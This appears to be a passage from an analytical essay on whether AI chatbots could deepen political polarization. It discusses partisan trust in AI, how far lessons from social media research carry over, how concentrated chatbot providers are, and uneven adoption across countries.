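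Neither party clearly led on AI. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats.

If the parties did divide over AI, politicians would have created the division, as they often have before, without needing chatbots to persuade anyone. But Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI moved further in either direction, so after such a split a chatbot might influence mainly supporters of the party that trusts it. Trust and use don't always go together, however. Democrats have become more skeptical of AI companies, but *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found that 27.8 percent of them used AI at work at least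 weekly in late 2025, compared with 22.5 percent of Republicans.

### How far does the record of social media carry over?

The comparison between countries is reassuring because it suggests that social media alone did not determine how polarized a democracy became. But chatbots differ from social media in several ways, most of which make the comparison less reassuring.

Conversations with chatbots have no audience, so they probably have fewer of the indirect effects that the social media experiments could not measure. People in Costello and colleagues' experiments were reluctant to repeat the conspiracy theories they had come to believe. The small effects on hostility in experiments may therefore be closer to the full effect for chatbots than for social media. But privacy also makes false beliefs a greater risk, because nobody else sees the claim and can object to it.

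A few companies provide most chatbots. About half of American adults now use them, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* puts ChatGPT at 44 percent, Gemini at 24 percent and Grok at 8 percent. A few companies also dominated social media, but people in each country wrote the posts, so a Norwegian's feed reflected Norwegian politics. A chatbot uses the same model in Norway as in the United States. One update could therefore affect dozens of countries in the same week, and comparing those countries would miss any effect they shared. The record is less reassuring here, although an audit of three or four chatbots would cover most users.

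Owners can also tell a chatbot what to argue. National institutions could soften the effect of social media because local parties and broadcasters decided what to post. A German party that needs coalition partners has a reason to moderate its own posts, but that doesn't restrain the instructions a company in California gives its model. Some countries may have stayed calm because of institutions that chatbots bypass, so the variety of past outcomes is less reassuring. Owners can also use this power to reduce harm in every country at once, as the difference between GPT-5.2 and its competitors shows.

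Chatbots are still becoming more persuasive, so both b and g could grow. Three of the four newer models raised belief in conspiracy theories by more than standard GPT-4o did, though the comparison is rough because the participants and instructions differed somewhat. Even so, findings that AI had little effect on the 2024 elections are weak evidence about its effect on those in 2028.

Chatbot use is uneven across countries, whereas the internet spread at nearly the same rate in all twelve democracies that Boxell and colleagues studied. South Koreans, for example, are now more than three times as likely as Britons to use chatbots for news. This unevenness will give researchers a better chance of estimating g than anyone had for social media if they measure how people feel about parties, and about people who disagree with them on other issues, before the slower countries catch up.
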